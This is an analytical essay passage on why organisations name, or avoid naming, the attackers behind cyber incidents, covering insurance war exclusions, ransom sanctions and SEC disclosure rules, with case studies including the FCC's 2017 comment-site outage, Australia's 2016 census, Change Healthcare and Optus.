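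Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) gives insurers slightly more room to attribute an attack to a state. If the affected country's government has not named a culprit, the insurer may rely on a "reasonable inference" from the evidence available to it. No clause quoted here mentions press releases, and Simmons & Simmons describes the new exclusions as largely untested, so it is unclear how much weight a judge would give a press release. But even a small effect can be expensive. If naming a state in a press release raises the insurer's chance of avoiding a $50 million payment from 5% to 20%, it costs the company $7.5 million on average. The company bears this cost even when the accusation is true, unlike the cost of exposure in the previous section's simple model.

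On 11 March 2026, during a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an attack shut down the worldwide operations of Stryker, an American medical device maker. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, and nobody demanded a ransom, according to *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026). That day, Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible. Stryker may not have known yet. But any company in its position could put an insurance claim at risk by confirming the link, even under the milder clause, which excludes attacks that form part of a war. Simmons & Simmons regards Handala's open loyalty to Iran as a useful clue, but not as proof that the state sponsored any particular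 attack.

### Ransoms and sanctions

A company that wants to pay a ransom has another reason not to name a state. US law forbids Americans to send money to people and organisations under sanctions, including the government of North Korea and several hacking groups. The US Treasury warned in 2021 that it can penalise a company for such a payment, along with the insurers and negotiators who help it pay, even if they did not know who would receive the money, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime.

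Before paying, a careful company therefore checks whether the attacker has any link to a sanctioned party. If it has already told the press that North Korea was behind the attack, it will find it very hard to claim later that it saw no such link. The safest course is to report the attack promptly and not pay. If a company does pay and the payment turns out to be illegal, the Treasury treats prompt reporting and cooperation as strong reasons for leniency. But a hospital that cannot open its patients' records may feel that it has to pay, which gives it a reason not to investigate too closely whether a foreign government was involved.

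Calling the attackers "criminals" does not remove the sanctions risk, because some criminals are sanctioned too. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian gang, and said its leader had also worked for Russian intelligence. In 2022 the security firm Mandiant reported that hackers linked to the gang had switched to ransomware that many other criminals used, probably to hide their identity and evade the sanctions. So both sides of a ransom negotiation may prefer that nobody identifies the attacker.

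### Retaliation and worried customers

Egan's fellow panellists worried about how the accused might respond. Callow called attribution "extremely risky" because it brings in third parties who may retaliate. A government may do so diplomatically, he warned, and a criminal gang may publish stolen data. Channel Dive gives no example of a company harmed this way. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because a government that punishes a company rarely gives the real reason.

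Google's experience in China is the best-known case. In January 2010 Google announced that it had been attacked from China and would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Two months later it moved the search service to Hong Kong, and it later lost most of its share of the Chinese market. Its refusal to censor probably contributed much more to that loss than the accusation did. Still, Google said that at least twenty other large companies had been targets, and few of them came forward. A company with factories or licences in the accused country has more to lose than one that sells nothing there.

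Customers may also react badly. Egan said that a foreign government can alarm them more than a thief does, and that such a story "sticks around longer". The first point applies most strongly to suppliers whose customers are themselves targets. A shop's customers want to know whether anyone can use their card numbers, but a government department that buys its telephone system from the breached company has to ask whether the spies were after the department and are still listening. It may want to inspect the supplier's network or cancel the contract.

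### What companies must tell investors

Those same customers are one reason regulators may object when a company doesn't name the state behind a hack. On 22 October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with four technology companies over their statements about the SolarWinds compromise, according to Davis Polk's *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures*. In that operation, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. All four companies were victims, and they settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

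In February 2021, the communications company Avaya told investors about "access to a limited number of Company email messages". According to Holland & Knight (2024), the SEC objected that Avaya had not disclosed that the intruder was likely a nation-state actor and had been in its systems unmonitored for a long time. Avaya also knew that the intruder had opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage. McDermott Will & Emery explain that the attacker's identity mattered because Avaya served large enterprises and governments.

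Check Point, a security company, left the general warnings about hacking in its filings almost unchanged after the intrusion. The SEC argued that its risks had changed, partly because the attacker was probably a state and had spent months in the network unmonitored, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. The SEC mainly faulted Unisys, which provides IT services, for describing cyber risks as hypothetical after two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data. It mainly faulted Mimecast, an email security company, for not disclosing what kind of code the attacker took or how many encrypted credentials the attacker accessed.

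Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* lists penalties of $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast. They total about $7 million, or 1% of the sum still in dispute in Merck's appeal. A company weighing a large insurance claim against a fine of this size might well choose not to mention a state's involvement. It is also unclear whether the SEC would have acted if the companies had left out only the attacker's identity, since Avaya and Check Point had omitted other facts too. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was second-guessing victims over details that did not matter to investors. McDermott Will & Emery notes that the SEC's newer disclosure rules don't require a company to identify the attacker.

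In December 2020 SolarWinds told investors that, according to its advisers, a nation state was probably responsible for the attack, but that it had not verified this. The disclosure did not protect it from a lawsuit over its own alleged failures. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated its security before the attack and played down the damage afterwards. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about what SolarWinds said after the attack, but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website. The statement described password and access controls that the SEC alleged were poor in practice. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

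The end of the case suggests that the SEC has become less eager to pursue breached companies, which makes silence somewhat safer. Speaking too soon is still risky for a listed company because its announcements are regulated statements. Egan pointed out that a company that later changes its mind about the attacker may have to issue a public correction.

### When each label pays

A company gains most from naming a state if it doesn't intend to pay a ransom and either has no cyber insurance or has a policy that covers state-backed attacks. It also helps if the company is privately owned and sells to ordinary consumers, who have little reason to think that a foreign government is interested in them. Public bodies are often in a similar position, because they have no shareholders to mislead and many have little or no insurance.

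A company is better off blaming criminals than a foreign state if it has a large insurance claim under a policy that strictly excludes state-backed attacks, or important business in the country it would otherwise accuse. Blaming criminals also reassures customers who fear espionage. But it leads people to ask why ordinary thieves got in, and it is dangerous for a listed company whose own investigators have already concluded that a state was responsible.

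Companies that don't know who attacked them can simply say nothing about the attacker, and lawyers will often recommend this even when the company does know. A listed company that supplies governments and has a strict insurance policy is in the hardest position. Its investors and customers may need to know that a state was involved, but its insurer could use the admission to refuse payment. It therefore has good reason to write "a sophisticated threat actor", which makes many readers think of a foreign government but gives the insurer much less to quote.

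## Outages blamed on attacks that did not cause them

Public bodies usually risk less than companies by naming an attacker, and they have sometimes blamed one for outages that began in their own systems. The best-documented example is the failure of a public comment website at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2017. The agency blamed unnamed "external actors" but never accused a state. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, later obtained emails, traffic data and interviews of a kind outsiders almost never see, and they show how the false explanation took shape.

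### The FCC's comment system

In 2017 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. On Sunday 7 May the comedian John Oliver asked viewers of his HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* to defend the rules by filing comments with the agency, and gave them a web address that led straight to the comment site. The comment system began to fail late that evening. A contractor measured a 3,116% increase in traffic between 7 and 8 May, according to the inspector general's report, as quoted in *FCC's Inspector General Finds Chairman Ajit Pai Made Up Claimed Denial of Service Attack* (Dampier, 2018).

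In a statement the FCC (2017) published on the Monday, its chief information officer, David Bray, said that "our analysis reveals" several DDoS attacks. He said the attackers had not been trying to comment themselves but had made it hard for others to do so.

Pai's chief of staff had doubts that same day and asked Bray whether a lot of people might simply be commenting at once. Bray answered that "we're 99.9% confident" outsiders were deliberately tying up the server, according to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System* (2018). Federal Times quotes more of the email, in which Bray wrote that Oliver had "invited the 'trolls'", including users of the message board 4Chan.

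Investigators learned that this confidence rested on two observations. Many visits to the site had not ended in a comment, and the supposed bots (automated programs) were coming from cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Neither is strong evidence of an attack. People who give up on a failing website also leave without commenting, and plenty of harmless software runs on rented servers. The FCC even had an interface that let other organisations' software submit comments.

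The inspector general instead examined when traffic spiked. The spikes coincided exactly with Oliver giving out the information on air, the episode's release on YouTube, and tweets about that release (CNN, 2018). A coordinated attack might have produced identical requests or large waves of simultaneous activity, but investigators found neither, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The FBI had no intelligence about an attack either. Investigators could not rule out a few small attempts to disrupt the site, but concluded that they had no measurable effect. Oliver's viewers and flaws in the system's design were the likely causes of the outage.

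No one could have told from the size of the surge alone whether it was an attack. The FCC had told senators that bot traffic rose by 3,000%, but the inspector general attributed a rise of almost exactly that size mostly to people who wanted to comment.

### What officials told Congress

In June 2017 Pai wrote to Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz that a "cyber-based attack" had disrupted the comment system, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*. He enclosed answers that Bray had reportedly prepared. The answers described a "non-traditional DDoS attack" by bots and cited "our analysis of the logs".

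Gizmodo had asked for that analysis under freedom of information law. On 19 July the FCC replied that the analysis came from "real time observation" by staff and "did not result in written documentation". Two days later Pai sent letters to six House members, enclosing answers in which the FCC still described a bot attack and said that an investigation was "ongoing". The inspector general found that nobody had done any analysis after the original press release.

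According to the same answers, the FCC had not called in the Department of Homeland Security because the FBI had agreed that the event was not a "significant cyber incident" as defined in a presidential directive. Two FBI employees told the inspector general's investigators that nobody had mentioned the directive and that the FBI does not classify attacks that way.

Gizmodo's *When Did Ajit Pai Know?* (2018) reports that the FCC's media director that summer called critical reporters "completely irresponsible" and said the agency had "voluminous documentation of this attack" in the form of logs. But logs can show an attack only after someone examines them, and these were "not readily available" when the inspector general asked for them.

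FCC staff had not classed the event as a security incident or prepared any of the documents that the agency's procedures required after one. This counts against the claim that the whole agency sincerely believed in the attack. It could also mean that the staff were badly organised, which would fit the rest of the episode.

### Who knew, and what Pai said

The agency's expert on the comment system did not share Bray's view of the cause. Tony Summerlin, a contractor who advised the IT group, told investigators that he had argued at length with Bray over the phrase "deliberate attempts by external actors". Someone on the staff of Oliver's programme had emailed the media office about a planned segment, but nobody told the IT group. Summerlin recalled that Bray was "furious" about this. With warning, the group might have prepared the system for heavy traffic.

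Investigators suspected that Bray, Summerlin and the chief information security officer, Leo Wong, had broken the law by giving Congress false information. They referred the matter to federal prosecutors in Washington on 18 January 2018, and the prosecutors declined to charge anyone on 7 June, according to Nextgov's *FCC Chief* (2018). The prosecutors gave no reasons, so it remains unsettled whether anyone lied. A friend speaking for Bray said that the inspector general's office had never contacted him for his account.

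The inspector general published the report on 7 August 2018. Pai had put out a statement the day before (Fleishman, 2018, *FCC Admits Its Website Wasn't Hacked During Net Neutrality Commenting*). He said that Bray, whom the previous administration had hired, had given inaccurate information to the chairman's office, Congress and the public. Pai also complained that he had inherited a culture in which IT staff were afraid to contradict Bray. Later that month, Pai told a Senate committee that he "did have doubts" at first but that Bray's confidence had persuaded him (MeriTalk, 2018). Pai testified that the inspector general told him in January 2018 that the claim was wrong and asked him to keep quiet while a criminal case was possible.

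The evidence supports part of this defence. The chief of staff asked the obvious question and got a false assurance. The inspector general concluded that "certain managers and staff" had described the event to Pai's office as a crime "rather than apparent shortcomings in the system", but also found that the agency as a whole had "misrepresented facts" and given Congress misleading answers. Pai's office helped search for the records that Gizmodo had requested, so by July 2017 it could have noticed that nobody had written an analysis. Free Press, which campaigned for net neutrality, pointed out that Bray was working for Pai at the time and that Pai's spokesman had made the claim about documentation. Schatz did not accept that silence had been the only way to protect the investigation.

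Bray, who ran the system that had failed, had an obvious interest in blaming an attack. Pai's interest is less clear. A surge caused by troublemakers would be weaker evidence of public opposition to the repeal, which the commission approved in December 2017, eight months before the correction. But an attack would also mean that members of the public had been unable to comment on Pai's proposal, and the letters to Congress stressed that 2.1 million comments had arrived that week anyway.

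The comment system had also failed in 2014, after a similar segment by Oliver. The FCC publicly attributed that failure to public interest, but according to Gizmodo, Bray leaked a claim to reporters that attackers were responsible. No evidence of a 2014 attack has emerged. Two errors in the same direction are not many, but together with the 99.9% confidence and the lack of analysis, they look more like a motivated guess than an honest error. The inspector general called the agency's claims "at best" the result of "a rush to judgment".

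### Australia's online census

In Australia there was a real attack, but it was small. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) had hired IBM to run an online census on 9 August 2016. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*, part of a Senate inquiry's report, describes four DDoS attacks that day. The first two caused very short outages and the third caused none. The fourth began at 7.28 pm, when households were submitting more than 7,000 forms a minute. Five minutes later the site was unavailable, and it did not reopen to the public for over 40 hours.

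In the early hours of the next morning, the ABS and IBM decided that an "overseas-based" DDoS attack had caused the outage. The word "overseas" had a technical basis. IBM's defence, known as Island Australia, was to ask internet providers to block all foreign traffic to the site, and IBM later learned that a link from Singapore had stayed open. But this shows only the route the traffic took. The attackers remain unknown, and officials did not name a country.

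Vocus, the company that supplied the Singapore link, measured a peak of 563 megabits per second, which it said was not significant by industry standards. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's cyber security adviser, reviewed the failure for the government and told the senators that these were "definitely small attacks" that should not have affected the system.

The attack took the census site offline because two other things went wrong. It filled the memory of one of the site's two routers, the devices that connected it to the internet. IBM restarted both routers, but it had configured the second one incorrectly, so that router lost its settings and left the site with only the link under attack. Meanwhile, a monitoring display malfunctioned under the strain and showed what looked like a spike in outgoing data. Staff feared that someone was stealing census forms, and the ABS closed the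 site. IBM was ready to reopen it about three hours after it failed, but the ABS kept it closed until staff were sure that no data had leaked and that another attack would not bring it down. The senators thought the decision to close the site was "entirely correct".

MacGibbon thought the site would have survived if any one of the three problems had been absent. So the ABS was right that an attack had set off the failure, but the attack should have been a minor nuisance. It became more than that because of failures by the people who had prepared the census.

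The senators heard that Nextgen, one of the two internet providers, had warned IBM that its list of addresses to block was incomplete. Nextgen had also offered its own protection against DDoS attacks. IBM turned this down because the product needed four weeks to learn the site's normal traffic and might mistake the rush on census night for an attack. The census used the product after the site reopened. Blocking foreign traffic was a poor sole defence because the site's password resets relied on traffic from abroad. IBM had simulated the failure of a router but had never switched one off and on again, which would have exposed the faulty settings. The ABS paid outside companies to test the site's capacity and code, but left IBM to test its own defence against DDoS attacks.

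Both the ABS and IBM looked better if people blamed a foreign attacker rather than a misconfigured router. But calling the outage an attack was also risky for the ABS, because it could make people think someone had stolen their personal details, and the bureau had to keep insisting that no data was lost.

Much of the later argument was about which Australian organisation was at fault. IBM blamed Nextgen and Vocus. Nextgen replied that it had used the settings IBM had tested successfully four days earlier, and the senators said they could not tell who was right. iStart's *Digital census great in theory* reported that the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, criticised both IBM and the ABS. In the Australian Treasury's *Statement on the MacGibbon Review* (2016), the minister responsible said that IBM had apologised and reached a confidential settlement with the government. The senators put the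 primary responsibility on the government. According to an earlier chapter of the Parliament of Australia report, IBM told them that in February 2015 the ABS was still considering not holding a 2016 census.

### The Mumbai blackout

On 12 October 2020 a power cut stopped Mumbai's trains and disrupted its hospitals and the stock exchange. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes the sequence of failures. Four high-voltage lines brought power into the city from the national grid. One had been out of service since a conductor snapped two days earlier, and a damaged insulator knocked out a second at about 4.30 am. After nine o'clock operators called for more hydroelectric power from within the city, but a fault soon shut down more than half of it. That overloaded the third line, which failed at about ten. The operators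 then saw the fourth line sparking and switched it off. An emergency scheme cut Mumbai off from the national grid so that it could run on its own power stations, but they could not meet demand and shut down too.

More than four months after the outage, The New York Times reported that Chinese hackers might have caused it. India and China had been in a military stand-off on their border since the previous spring. On 1 March 2021 Nitin Raut, the energy minister of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, said there was "truth in the claims", according to BOOM. He said this before receiving a detailed report from the state's cyber police, which he said was due that evening.

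The police were more cautious. The state's home minister, Anil Deshmukh, said their analysis "mentioned the possibility of cyber sabotage", The Wire reported. They had found signs of 14 Trojan horses (malicious programs disguised as harmless ones), of attempts to log in from blacklisted internet addresses, and of 8 gigabytes of unexplained data from a foreign server. Two days later Raut cited the police findings in the state assembly but omitted their qualification, saying that the blackout had been a cyberattack, according to The Quint (2021).

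By then India's central power minister, R. K. Singh, had contradicted the state. He blamed the blackout on "human error" and said attempted cyberattacks on power installations had nothing to do with it, Deccan Herald (2021) reported. Singh cited two teams of investigators and said there was no evidence to blame China or Pakistan for the attempts, according to The Quint.

Singh's position on the cause of the blackout is much better supported. The engineering account explains each step without a hacker. Malware on a computer shows that someone got in, but it doesn't show that they cut the power. To show that hackers caused the blackout, the police would have needed something like a record of a malicious command that switched off a line or a generator, and neither minister offered one.

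The source of the malware is still disputed. Idaho National Laboratory considers it likely that the intruders worked for the Chinese government, and notes that the grid's operators did not know they were there. The laboratory worked from public sources, so its attribution depends on other people's evidence. If that attribution is correct, the state's ministers were right that hostile intruders had broken into the grid but wrong that they had caused the blackout.

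Raut had much to gain from the sabotage story, because a state-owned company ran much of the transmission network and the state's control centre was responsible for balancing supply and demand. According to The Free Press Journal, the state's electricity regulator said the prolonged power cut "could have been avoided" and noted that the power companies and the control centre had known since the early hours that the lines were in a critical state. Singh wasn't neutral either, because his party was in opposition in Maharashtra and his government was responsible for the national grid and for relations with China.

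Most of the recommended remedies were for the power system. In its final report in May 2021, the regulator's expert committee called for a new substation, more transmission capacity and an immediate review of the emergency scheme, according to T&D India. The cyber police had asked for better passwords and for separating the office network from the one that controls the grid, which are sensible precautions but would not have prevented that morning's outage.

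### Slovakia's health insurer

A politician can also exaggerate an attack when there is little or no outage to explain. On 24 January 2025 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a massive cyberattack on Všeobecná zdravotná poisťovňa, the state-owned health insurer. He presented it as part of a campaign against a disobedient government and linked it to Ukraine, which denied any involvement. The insurer appears to have kept working. The incident seems to have been phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into opening a file or giving away a password. Large organisations receive such messages all the time.

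Fico needed a distraction from street protests more than an excuse for the insurer. That same day, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the government and its friendlier policy towards Russia. Fico was also in a dispute with Ukraine, which had stopped carrying Russian gas to Slovakia at the start of the month. The accusation would have sounded plausible to many Slovaks, because a serious cyberattack had disabled the country's land registry a few weeks earlier. The public still does not know who sent the messages to the insurer. Fico produced no public evidence that Ukraine had, and almost anyone can send a phishing message.

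### Venezuela's missing results

Venezuela's government used a claimed attack to explain why it was withholding information. On the night of the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the National Electoral Council announced that Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote and said that an attack on its data transmission system had delayed the count. The next day the attorney general, Tarek William Saab, said that the attack had come from North Macedonia and accused opposition politicians of involvement. Officials did not accuse a foreign government at that point.

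The council had still not published results for individual polling stations when Maduro began a new term in January 2025. An attack could explain only a short delay, because each voting machine prints a paper tally of its results before sending them to the council. Party witnesses are entitled to copies. An attack on the transmission system might delay the electronic count, but it would not change the paper tallies, which the council could have collected and published within days or weeks.

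The opposition's witnesses gathered tallies from more than 80% of the machines, and the opposition posted them online. They showed its candidate, Edmundo González, beating Maduro by about 67% to 30%. A panel of experts that the United Nations had sent to the election examined a small sample and found that they had the security features of genuine tallies. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the vote at the electoral council's invitation, said it had seen no evidence of a cyberattack. Jennie Lincoln, who led its mission, said that the machines sent their results by telephone line and satellite phone, and that companies that monitor such attacks had not detected one that night.

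In August 2024 Venezuela's supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, confirmed his election victory and declared that a massive cyberattack had taken place, but it published no technical evidence that outsiders could check. Some hostile traffic may well have reached the electoral council's systems, since most election authorities attract it. Maduro's officials had more at stake than any of the others who blamed an attack, because the detailed results could have shown that he had lost.

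## Real attacks pinned on the wrong attacker

A company that has suffered a real attack can excuse itself by making the attacker sound more formidable than the evidence suggests. Bryan Sartin, who led the Verizon team that investigated breaches for other companies, saw clients do this several times. In 2011 he said that blaming an "advanced persistent threat" had "become the perfect excuse", according to Computerwoche's *Verizon*. The term, which caught on after Google disclosed an attack from China, means a sophisticated, targeted theft of data by people working for a government.

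Typically, a month or two after Sartin's team finished its analysis, one of the investigators would send Sartin a link to a statement in which the client blamed an advanced persistent threat. The client already had the findings by then, so early confusion can't explain why the statement contradicted them. Some clients may still have believed their own statements, since many attacks at the time came through computers in China, whoever was behind them. This was because the country had more than 400 million internet users and many of their machines lacked security updates. Sartin named no clients and gave no figures, so how common the practice was is hard to tell. Investigators usually owe their clients confidentiality, and the public seldom learns of such contradictions.

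### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American insurers, doctors and pharmacies. More than half of the country's medical claims went through it, according to a Justice Department lawsuit cited in the Los Angeles Times' *UnitedHealth blames a ‘nation-state’ for a hack disrupting pharmacy orders*. On 21 February 2024, hackers encrypted its systems with ransomware. The company disconnected the systems to stop the damage spreading, and many pharmacies could no longer check patients' insurance.

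UnitedHealth Group detected the ransomware on the day of the attack, according to its written answers to the US Senate, *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. The company's *Form 8-K* (2024), signed the next day, described the attacker to investors as "suspected nation-state associated" but did not mention ransomware.

The omission seems to have misled at least one outside expert. Deron Grzetich of the consultancy West Monroe told Healthcare Dive that North Korea was probably not responsible, because it used ransomware in most of its attacks. Grzetich also found it unclear why a state would want to disrupt American pharmacies. When the publication asked UnitedHealth for more information, a spokesperson sent the previous day's statement.

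On 26 February, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the hackers worked for BlackCat, a ransomware gang also known as ALPHV, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2024). Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, told Reuters he knew of no links between the gang and a state.

UnitedHealth withdrew its claim in two steps. In its annual report on 28 February, it said it believed "cybercrime threat actors" were responsible, according to CRN's *UnitedHealth Confirms Cybercrime Was Motive In Change Healthcare Cyberattack*. The next day it confirmed that the attackers had identified themselves as BlackCat. Reuters reported in Insurance Journal that by then the gang had boasted online of stealing millions of records, in a message it quickly deleted.

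The hackers had got in through an ordinary weakness. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, said in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that on 12 February they had used a stolen login to enter a remote-work portal. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that the login belonged to a low-level customer support employee and that someone had posted it in a chat group that advertised stolen passwords. It also alleges that nobody at the company noticed the intruder until the encryption began nine days later, and that the hacker could disable the backups because the company had not isolated them from the main systems.

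UnitedHealth's policy required multi-factor authentication on applications open to the internet. The company told the Senate that it had acquired Change in late 2022 and was still bringing the old server up to standard. In December 2023 the FBI and two other federal agencies warned that BlackCat was encouraging its affiliates, the hackers who carry out attacks with its software for a share of the ransom, to target health care. The agencies recommended multi-factor authentication, as the Senate HELP Committee (2024) pointed out in a letter to Witty.

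On 1 March a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to BlackCat received about $22 million, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Witty later testified that he had decided to pay. The payment did not secure the data, because BlackCat kept all the money and shut down, and the unpaid affiliate took a copy of the data to another gang, which demanded a second ransom, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The company's final count of people affected was 192.7 million (Becker's Hospital Review, *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*), which is more than half the population of the United States.

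### What UnitedHealth may have known

UnitedHealth's first filing has a plausible innocent explanation. The company wrote it a day after discovering the attack, used the word "suspected" and changed its account within a week. BlackCat's members speak Russian, and Russia's government has long tolerated gangs that attack foreigners. Investigators who found signs of Russian-speaking hackers in a network that military pharmacies also relied on could reasonably have worried that a state was involved. The company might also have used "nation-state associated" loosely, to describe a gang that a government merely tolerates. A ransom demand does not rule out a state either, as NotPetya showed.

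But ransomware usually suggests criminals, because state hackers tend to be stealthier and focus on spying and theft, as CRN's *UnitedHealth Optum Cyberattack Pinned On Ransomware, Not Nation-State* explained at the time. The federal warning in December had described BlackCat's methods in technical detail, so investigators could compare the attack with them. The SEC's rules do not require a company to identify its attacker, so UnitedHealth volunteered an uncertain suspicion while leaving out a fact it had already established. Its lawyers may have had a reason, such as not wanting to discuss ransomware before deciding whether to negotiate.

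The correction may also have helped the company. It came no more than two days before the payment to BlackCat, and continued suspicion of a foreign government would have complicated the sanctions check. No public evidence shows that this influenced UnitedHealth, and Reuters had already undermined the original claim.

A deliberate lie would have been risky. UnitedHealth had contacted the FBI within hours and brought in the security firm Mandiant, so others could examine the evidence, and ransomware gangs often publicise their victims to pressure them. A motivated guess or an honest error is more likely, and the missing reference to ransomware makes a motivated guess slightly more likely than an honest error.

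Internal records could settle the question. Ransomware gangs usually leave a note telling the victim how to negotiate. If the people drafting the filing already knew that the note or the gang's first message identified BlackCat, the innocent explanation would be very hard to defend. If the FBI or Mandiant had told them that a state was probably involved, that explanation would look much stronger. Drafts of the filing would show who added the phrase and whether anyone objected. In his prepared testimony, Witty called the attackers criminals and did not explain the earlier suspicion. In October, Senator Wyden (2024) was still asking for the company's past security audits, which could show whether anyone had warned it about the server.

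Blaming a state does not seem to have given UnitedHealth much legal protection. The federal health department opened an investigation into the company's compliance with health privacy rules, according to *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* (HHS). Nebraska's complaint quotes the nation-state claim, but Nebraska objects mainly that the filing described a total shutdown of Change's platform as the isolation of some systems. A judge has let that case proceed. In August 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes 2026) reported that two groups of shareholders were also suing.

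### JPMorgan and the Russian theory

In the summer of 2014 hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from the American bank JPMorgan Chase. On 27 August Bloomberg cited two unnamed people familiar with the FBI's investigation, and reported that the bureau was looking into whether the attack was Russian retaliation for US sanctions over Ukraine. Bloomberg said the hackers might be criminals from Russia or elsewhere in eastern Europe, but also reported that security experts thought the attack was far beyond the ability of ordinary criminals. In early October The New York Times cited people briefed on the matter who believed the hackers had at least loose connections with Russian officials.

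Later that month the FBI said it had seen no sign that the attack was a response to sanctions. In November 2015 federal prosecutors charged two Israelis, Gery Shalon and Ziv Orenstein, and an American, Joshua Aaron, over a large fraud operation. The ring used stolen contact details to persuade people to buy cheap shares, then sold its own once the price had risen. The early clues had correctly pointed to Russia, but people had read too much into them. The hacker, Andrei Tyurin, was Russian but worked with Shalon. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received a 12-year sentence.

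JPMorgan did not publicly accuse anyone, and its October disclosure to investors did not name an attacker. The Russian theory spread through anonymous sources, and it is unclear from the news stories whether most of them worked for the government, the bank or someone else. At least one was a senior official, who told The New York Times that President Obama's advisers kept asking whether the attack was theft or retaliation by Putin, and that nobody knew for sure. According to a later Bloomberg report, the bank's security chiefs, who were former military officers, suspected the Russian government, while federal investigators leaned towards criminals. This shows that the theory had supporters inside the bank, but not that they leaked it.

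The theory made the bank look less careless than it had been, whoever spread it. In December 2014 The New York Times reported that the hackers had used an employee's stolen login on a server that the bank had neglected to protect with two-factor authentication. A decade later, the same omission let hackers into Change Healthcare.

### Musk and the "Ukraine area"

After the X outage of March 2025, Elon Musk, the platform's owner, spread suspicion about who was responsible, both on X and on television. He hinted at Ukraine, but nobody has publicly established who attacked X, so the hint is unsupported, though not proved false.

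Even the internet addresses he cited are in doubt. Wired spoke to researchers who had watched the traffic arrive in five waves, and one did not find Ukraine among the top 20 places it came from. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, identified a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of cameras and video recorders. It was sending traffic directly to X's servers, including some that X had left outside its protective service and later moved behind it. The researchers could see only part of the traffic, so X's own logs might show more from Ukraine.

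A pro-Palestinian group called Dark Storm Team claimed responsibility on Telegram. That claim is also weak evidence, because such groups gain attention by claiming famous outages and sometimes take credit for attacks that others carried out.

A foreign attack was less embarrassing for Musk than exposed servers. He may also have had a political reason to mention Ukraine. The day before the outage, he had posted that its front line would collapse if he switched off Starlink, his satellite internet service. An earlier incident makes an honest error somewhat less likely. In August 2024, when a live conversation with Donald Trump on X started about 40 minutes late, Musk blamed a "massive" DDoS attack. A source at the company told The Verge that there had been no such attack. But the source was anonymous, and Musk did not mention a foreign country that time, so the incident is far from proof of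 a habit.

### "Sophisticated" as an excuse

A company can get much of the same benefit without naming a country. In September 2022 the Australian telecoms company Optus disclosed that someone had stolen personal details of up to 9.8 million current and former customers. Its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, called the attack sophisticated. She said the attacker's internet address had kept moving between European countries, an effect that rented relays can easily produce.

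Four days after the announcement, an interviewer suggested to Clare O'Neil, the home affairs minister, that she did not accept the attack was sophisticated. "Well, it wasn't," O'Neil replied. She called it "quite a basic hack" and said Optus had effectively left the window open. Bayer Rosmarin answered that Optus had encrypted the data and had several layers of protection. An anonymous person who claimed to have the data demanded US$1 million on a web forum, published about 10,000 records, and then withdrew the demand and apologised. A foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to behave like this.

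O'Neil had her own reasons to blame Optus, since voters might otherwise have asked why the government's rules had not prevented the breach. But the communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, later supported her account in a lawsuit against the company, alleging that a coding error in 2018 had disabled the access controls on an interface through which software could request customer records. Optus found and fixed the error on its main website in August 2021, but missed the same error on a second web address, which stayed open to the internet until the attack even though Optus no longer needed it. The regulator said that the attacker had needed no advanced skills or inside knowledge, only "a simple process of trial and error".

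Optus admitted the coding error but argued that the attacker had been determined, imitating normal customers and switching between tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection. Both claims could be true. Companies that call an attack "sophisticated" rarely specify whether they mean how the intruder got in, moved around afterwards or avoided detection. Witty was more precise than most when he testified that the hackers at Change Healthcare had moved through its systems "in more sophisticated ways" once inside, which left the missing login protection as the reason they got in.

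The word is also safer to use than an accusation against a state. It has no agreed threshold, so nobody can prove it false, and no foreign government has a reason to deny it. An outsider can challenge it only by finding out how the attack worked, and Optus tried to keep its best evidence private. It had hired the consultancy Deloitte to investigate the breach, then argued in a customer lawsuit that Deloitte's report was legally privileged. The Federal Court rejected the argument in November 2023, and Optus lost its appeal in May 2024. Until the regulator's detailed allegations became public in June 2024, 21 months after the breach, customers had little evidence beyond the conflicting accounts of the company and the minister.

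## State attacks that succeeded through preventable weaknesses

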